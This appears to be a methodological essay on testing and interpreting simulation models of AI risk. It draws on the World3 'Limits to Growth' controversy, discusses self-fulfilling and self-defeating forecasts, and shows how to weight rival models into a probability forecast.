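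Even plentiful data may not be enough to determine how people react. When Hong and colleagues fitted their model to 90, 120 and 150 days of data from Texas, the incentives they inferred were qualitatively different each time. The model implied waves that grow at first when fitted to 90 days, but waves that shrink when fitted to 120 or 150. AI forecasters have much less data, and would be unwise to infer a society's willingness to regulate from its response to one incident.

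### Tests that are possible now

A modeller can test parts of an AI risk model, but nobody can yet validate a complete one, because that would require many histories, some ending in catastrophe.

Single links in a feedback model are the easiest to check. An earlier example assumed that public concern halves every year after an incident. If so, half of any jump in concern caused by the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face should be gone by July 2027. Pollsters could check this by repeating the same question. If they found that 80% of the jump remained, it would take about three years to halve. After the 34 months that California needed to pass a law, 53% of the jump would remain instead of 14%, which would change the model's forecast of whether support lasts long enough.

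Delays can be measured from dated records, such as the days on which a legislator introduces a bill, a governor signs it and an agency first enforces it. The usual mistake is to average only the incidents that led to a law. Suppose that four incidents out of ten led to laws after two years, and the other six have led to none after five. The average delay for those four is two years, but the median for all ten is more than five. A model with a two-year delay would make regulation look far more dependable than it is.

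Modellers can also publish short-range predictions in advance, such as next quarter's capability scores, the number of incidents that companies disclose and the progress of particular bills. As with SEIRb, the modeller should run the model with and without the loop and compare both with a naive forecast. Gozzi and colleagues' best model beat its baseline nearly 70% of the time. A model of AI risk that was no better than its baseline would win at least 14 of 20 independent comparisons by luck about 6% of the time, but would win at least 70 of 100 only about once in 25,000 times. Forecasts about AI are rarely independent, so a modeller would need more of them.

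A single dramatic prediction is a weaker test of a model. The AI Futures Project has forecast that AI will be able to replace human researchers in 2027 unless developers slow down. Suppose one model gives this a 60% chance and another gives it 30%. If it happens, the evidence favours the first model by only two to one. The forecasters would also need to say beforehand what counts as slowing down, because otherwise they could attribute a miss to a slowdown.

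Finally, a modeller can test the regulatory loop on older technologies. A small test would use the seven nuclear, ozone and epidemic cases described earlier, setting the parameters from six, predicting the seventh, and repeating this for each case. A better test would add technologies that caused alarm but no regulation, since a model fitted only to famous disasters will overpredict regulatory action. Older technologies can't test the loop in which AI speeds up AI research, because they have no equivalent loop. Nuclear reactors, for example, didn't design better reactors.

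## What a model run entitles a forecaster to claim

A modeller can learn something from running a model of AI risk that hasn't been fully validated, but how much the modeller may claim depends on how the model has been tested. The table lists four kinds of claim from weakest to strongest, with examples from the two-stock AI model.

| Claim | Example | Testing it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility: this mechanism could happen | A slow response lets AI capability overshoot | One run that shows it, with checked code and believable inputs |
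| Pattern: this follows if these links hold | Capability levels off if society responds strongly enough and at once | Sensitivity analysis of both the parameters and the structure |
| Policy: this works better than that | Removing a two-year delay lowers the risk more than a 50% stronger response does | Both policies run under the same range of assumptions, including those of critics, and evidence that the real policy would change the link it changes in the model |
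| Probability: this outcome has this chance by this date | The ten-year risk is 68% | Measured inputs, defensible weights for rival structures, and successful forecasts of new data |

A policy claim can be sound even when the probabilities are badly wrong. In the two-stock model, for example, the factor of 0.02 that turns the gap into a yearly hazard is a guess. The table shows the ten-year risk with the original factor and with one a tenth as large.

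| Policy | Risk, factor of 0.02 | Risk, factor of 0.002 |
|---|---|---|
| Two-year delay, response of 0.5 | 68% | 11% |
| Two-year delay, response of 0.75 | 26% | 3% |
| No delay, response of 0.5 | 18% | 2% |

The probabilities fall enormously, but the policies stay in the same order. That order depends on how much stronger the response could become. If a government could double its response to 1 but kept the two-year delay, the risk would be about 18%, the same as if it had removed the delay. An even stronger response would reduce the risk further. So the modeller can claim that a faster response reduces risk more than a stronger one unless the response could at least double, and only within this model's structure.

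### How World3's claims grew

The World3 team had good support for a pattern claim, since growth ended in collapse in most of the runs they tried. They told readers of *The Limits to Growth* that their graphs were "not exact predictions" and indicated only how the system tends to behave, as Seefried (2011) recounts in *Towards The Limits to Growth*, a history of the book's reception. But in the introduction, Meadows, Meadows and colleagues (1972) also wrote that if growth trends continued unchanged, growth would end within a hundred years. They described a sudden and uncontrollable decline in population and industry as the "most probable result", which is the language of a probability claim, although they had not calculated a probability.

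The introduction also says that a computer can trace the consequences of the assumptions "without error". This is true of the arithmetic, but a reader could easily think it applies to the world as well. The team added that they didn't expect further revisions to change their broad conclusions much. Four years later, Vermeulen and De Jongh found that three 10% changes prevented the model's population collapse.

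American Scientist reports that Forrester went on to advise a congressional committee that investment in industry and food production should be cut to slow population growth. To support such harsh advice, he would have needed to show that it worked better than the alternatives in his critics' models as well as his own.

The book sold around 12 million copies, by Seefried's figures, and appeared in more than thirty languages. Some readers drew much stronger conclusions from it than the team had. The British magazine *The Ecologist* argued from the simulations that society would inevitably break down unless people moved to small, self-sufficient communities under a state that controlled population. Herbert Gruhl, a West German member of parliament deeply impressed by the book, wanted a strong state to limit births and consumption, as a dictatorship if necessary. Neither conclusion came from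 World3, which doesn't represent forms of government.

The exaggeration eventually hurt the book. According to Resilience's *Cassandra's curse*, a sympathetic account, by the late 1980s people remembered only that the book had predicted some catastrophe at some point. Many took the oil crisis to be that catastrophe, so when oil became plentiful again, they thought the book had been wrong.

Gaya Herrington's comparison of World3 with data, published in November 2020, had a similar reception. Coverage the next summer included Vice's *New research vindicates 1972 MIT prediction that society will collapse soon* and Live Science's *Society is right on track for a global collapse*, which put the collapse within two decades if priorities didn't change. *Data Science and Apocalyptic Prophecy* (Lockhart, 2021) lists other outlets whose headlines suggested that collapse was on schedule. The headline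 of an interview by Boyle (2022) in *The Independent* gave the year as 2040.

Herrington responded to the coverage in the Club of Rome's *What a 50-year-old world model tells us about a way forward today* (2022), writing that neither she nor the 1972 book had predicted the end of the world. She said she had noticed warning signals and called for action. But she also argued that World3's close match with data was a reason to take its dynamics seriously, including its steep declines. However, the scenarios she compared hardly diverge before 2020. In *Appropriate Summary Statistics for Evaluating the Historical Fit of System Dynamics Models*, Sterman (1983) had already called a model's fit to past data a weak test that adds little, if anything, to confidence in the model.

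### A policy tool or a warning

In *On Accuracy, Precision and the Real World*, a paper for the US research institute RAND Corporation, Wendy Allen (1975) examined what Forrester and Meadows thought made a model valid, and how two modified versions of the world model had been used to judge its value for policy. She concluded that they generally overstated the case for it as a policy tool, and that models of this kind needed much more scientific work before policymakers could rely on them.

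Defenders reply that the book was a warning, and that a warning can be useful without being a reliable forecast. Seefried agrees that the book was meant to stir up public opinion to prevent the disaster it described. Meadows and colleagues also argued that decisions can't wait for perfect models, because people will base them on some model anyway, even if it is only in their heads.

The defence works for cheap precautions. A model showing that a disaster is possible can be reason enough to collect better data or prepare a plan. The defence works less well for limiting the growth of population and capital, which would impose large costs on people who are still poor. Anyone recommending such limits needs a well-tested policy claim, and Allen's criticism still applies.

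The defence that a forecast served as a warning can also become impossible to refute, because its defenders can say the warning was right if collapse comes and that it worked if collapse doesn't. A defender who credits the warning with preventing a disaster should have to name something people did because of it and show that this could have prevented the disaster.

Allen's verdict doesn't apply to every model. In 1982 the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised the US Congress, reviewed five global modelling studies. It found that federal agencies were increasingly using models, and it considered models to have proved their value over the years. OTA wanted to make them more useful to decision-makers, and did not try to confirm or disprove their predictions.

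### Is the product the output or the diagram?

Some modellers build a simulation for its output. Others think the main benefit is having to state every cause and effect explicitly, and they use the output mainly to check that the resulting model is consistent. The 2026 model for pausing AI is an example of the second approach.

A model built for its output should be judged by how well it forecasts, and one built for its diagram by whether people learn something from it, such as a link they had missed or a quantity that someone should measure. Problems arise when people build a model for its diagram and then quote its output, because that output supports at most the claim that something could happen.

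The pausing-AI team reported that as their model grew, they became aware of more things they didn't know. They had to write their assumptions down precisely enough to calculate with, and found that this made them uncomfortable with assumptions they had never examined. This is the opposite of the effect that critics of system dynamics object to, in which precise numbers make poorly understood ideas look settled.

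This is believable as an account of what happened to the people who built the model, but readers are in a different position. Brewer's *An Analyst's View of the Uses and Abuses of Modeling for Decisionmaking* (1975) found that the users of models didn't know how the information in them had been produced, and that the experts responsible often didn't care. World3 contains more than 400 constants, table entries and starting values. American Scientist's columnist had written about the model twenty years earlier, but didn't fully appreciate how many subtle decisions it contained until after rewriting the program. The Sussex group used "computer fetishism" to mean the habit of giving a computer model more authority than the human assumptions behind it.

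Building a model can show its builders how much they don't know without making this visible to anyone else. A simple experiment could measure how much readers miss. Researchers would show one group only a model's graph and another group the same graph with every guessed input marked, then ask both groups for a range for the outcome. If the first group gave much narrower ranges, the graph alone would not be conveying the builders' uncertainty.

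### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Unlike a forecast of an eclipse, a forecast about people can change what they do. Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, discusses a standard example in which an economist predicts that a glut will lower the price of wheat. Farmers believe the forecast and plant less, so the glut never comes. According to *Performative Prediction* (2023), the economist Oskar Morgenstern thought such reactions made reliable public forecasts of the economy impossible.

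Suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe is 30% if a government does nothing and 5% if it acts, and that it acts whenever the published forecast is above 20%. Then no single number is a correct forecast, because publishing anything above 20% makes the risk 5%, and publishing 20% or less makes it 30%. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) defines a correct forecast as one that equals the probability that results from publishing it, and shows that such a forecast may not exist.

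A correct forecast can exist if people react to it gradually. If the risk starts at 30% and falls by one point for each percentage point in the published forecast, publishing 15% produces a risk of 15%. In 1954 Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon argued that a correct forecast is possible in principle as long as the outcome varies continuously with the forecast. Harel objects that this condition often fails because some outcomes, such as whether a law passes, are all-or-nothing. But if a higher forecast only makes the law steadily more likely to pass, the risk still changes smoothly.

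Forecasts of a race can have the opposite problem, in that more than one forecast can be correct. Suppose two states have a 90% chance of racing if they believe a forecast that a race is likely, and a 10% chance if they believe a forecast that it is unlikely. Either 90% or 10% would be correct if published, but publishing 90% would make a race likely. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that forecasters can always find predictions that pass strict statistical tests, even when the predictions influence events, but that these predictions aren't always desirable. A forecaster could therefore have an excellent record partly because their forecasts caused harm.

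Boeken and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts, one for each possible response. In the government example, "30% without action, 5% with it" is correct whatever the government does. This works only if the forecast has no effect on the outcome except through the response it names. If the forecast also frightened developers into slowing down, the forecaster would have to include that response too.

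Even then, ordinary scoring can reward dishonesty. Under squared error, a common score, an honest forecaster's average penalty is p × (1 − p) when the true probability is p. Here that is 0.21 if the government doesn't act and about 0.05 if it does. Suppose the government acts only when the forecast risk without action is above 40%. A forecaster who believes that risk is 30% can publish 50%, prompt the government to act, and get the lower average penalty. The exaggerated forecast is never checked, because it applies only if the government doesn't act.

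Honest forecasts are hard to judge afterwards. If a decade passes safely after a widely believed warning, the warning may have worked, the forecast may have been too high, or the world may have been lucky. Even if the risk was 30%, there was a 70% chance of a safe decade. Forecasters can narrow down the explanations by recording who saw the forecast, what those people did and when. Harel suggests comparing a theory's predictions from before and after people came to believe it. That could work for repeated measurements, such as quarterly counts of AI incidents, but not for a single catastrophe.

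### Bringing a model into a probability forecast

A forecaster who needs a probability shouldn't take it from one model. *Understanding World Models* describes global models whose results ranged from mass starvation in the 21st century to prosperity for two or three times the then-current population. Using several models doesn't solve this problem if their builders share the same outlook. *Choice and Linkage of Large Scale Forecasting Models* contrasts econometrics, which relies mainly on data, with system dynamics, which relies more on consistency with the builder's view of the world.

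A forecaster does better to choose models that differ in structure, including one without feedback loops, and to use each to estimate the probability of the same event by the same date. The forecaster should set each model's weight before seeing the results, based on how well it has done in tests. Models that share code or parameter values should also share a weight, or one mistake will count several times. The forecaster should also reserve some weight for structures nobody has modelled.

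| Model | Weight | Ten-year risk | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback loops | 30% | 10% | 3 points |
| Regulation arrives promptly | 25% | 5% | 1.25 points |
| Race, with late regulation | 25% | 40% | 10 points |
| Structures not modelled | 20% | 20%, but anywhere from 1% to 60% | 4 points |

The contributions add up to about 18%. Varying the last row's risk across its range changes the total from 14% to 26%, so the forecaster should publish that range along with the separate results. More than half of the total comes from the race model, and a reader who thinks a race is unlikely needs to know that.

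A forecaster has to judge how much probability to reserve for structures the model leaves out, but past revisions can inform that judgement. In 2025, for example, better modelling moved the AI Futures Project's dates for automated coding by years, so reserving only 1% or 2% would be too little.

Finally, the forecaster should publish in advance what would count against each model. Suppose the prompt-regulation model gives an 80% chance that a law requiring safety tests before release will pass by the end of 2028, the race model gives 20%, and the other two rows give 50%. If no such law passes, Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the chance the model gave to that result, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 100%. The race model's weight rises from 25% to 40%, the prompt-regulation model's falls to 10%, and the combined risk rises to about 24%. If the law does pass, those two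 weights are reversed and the risk falls to 13%. (This leaves each model's own risk figure unchanged.)

One missed prediction like this should shift the weights among the models without ruling any of them out. The forecaster should name a result that would rule one out, such as five serious, widely reported incidents, none of which leads to a binding rule within three years. If the builders of the prompt-regulation model can't accept that test or suggest another, the model should carry no weight in the forecast.
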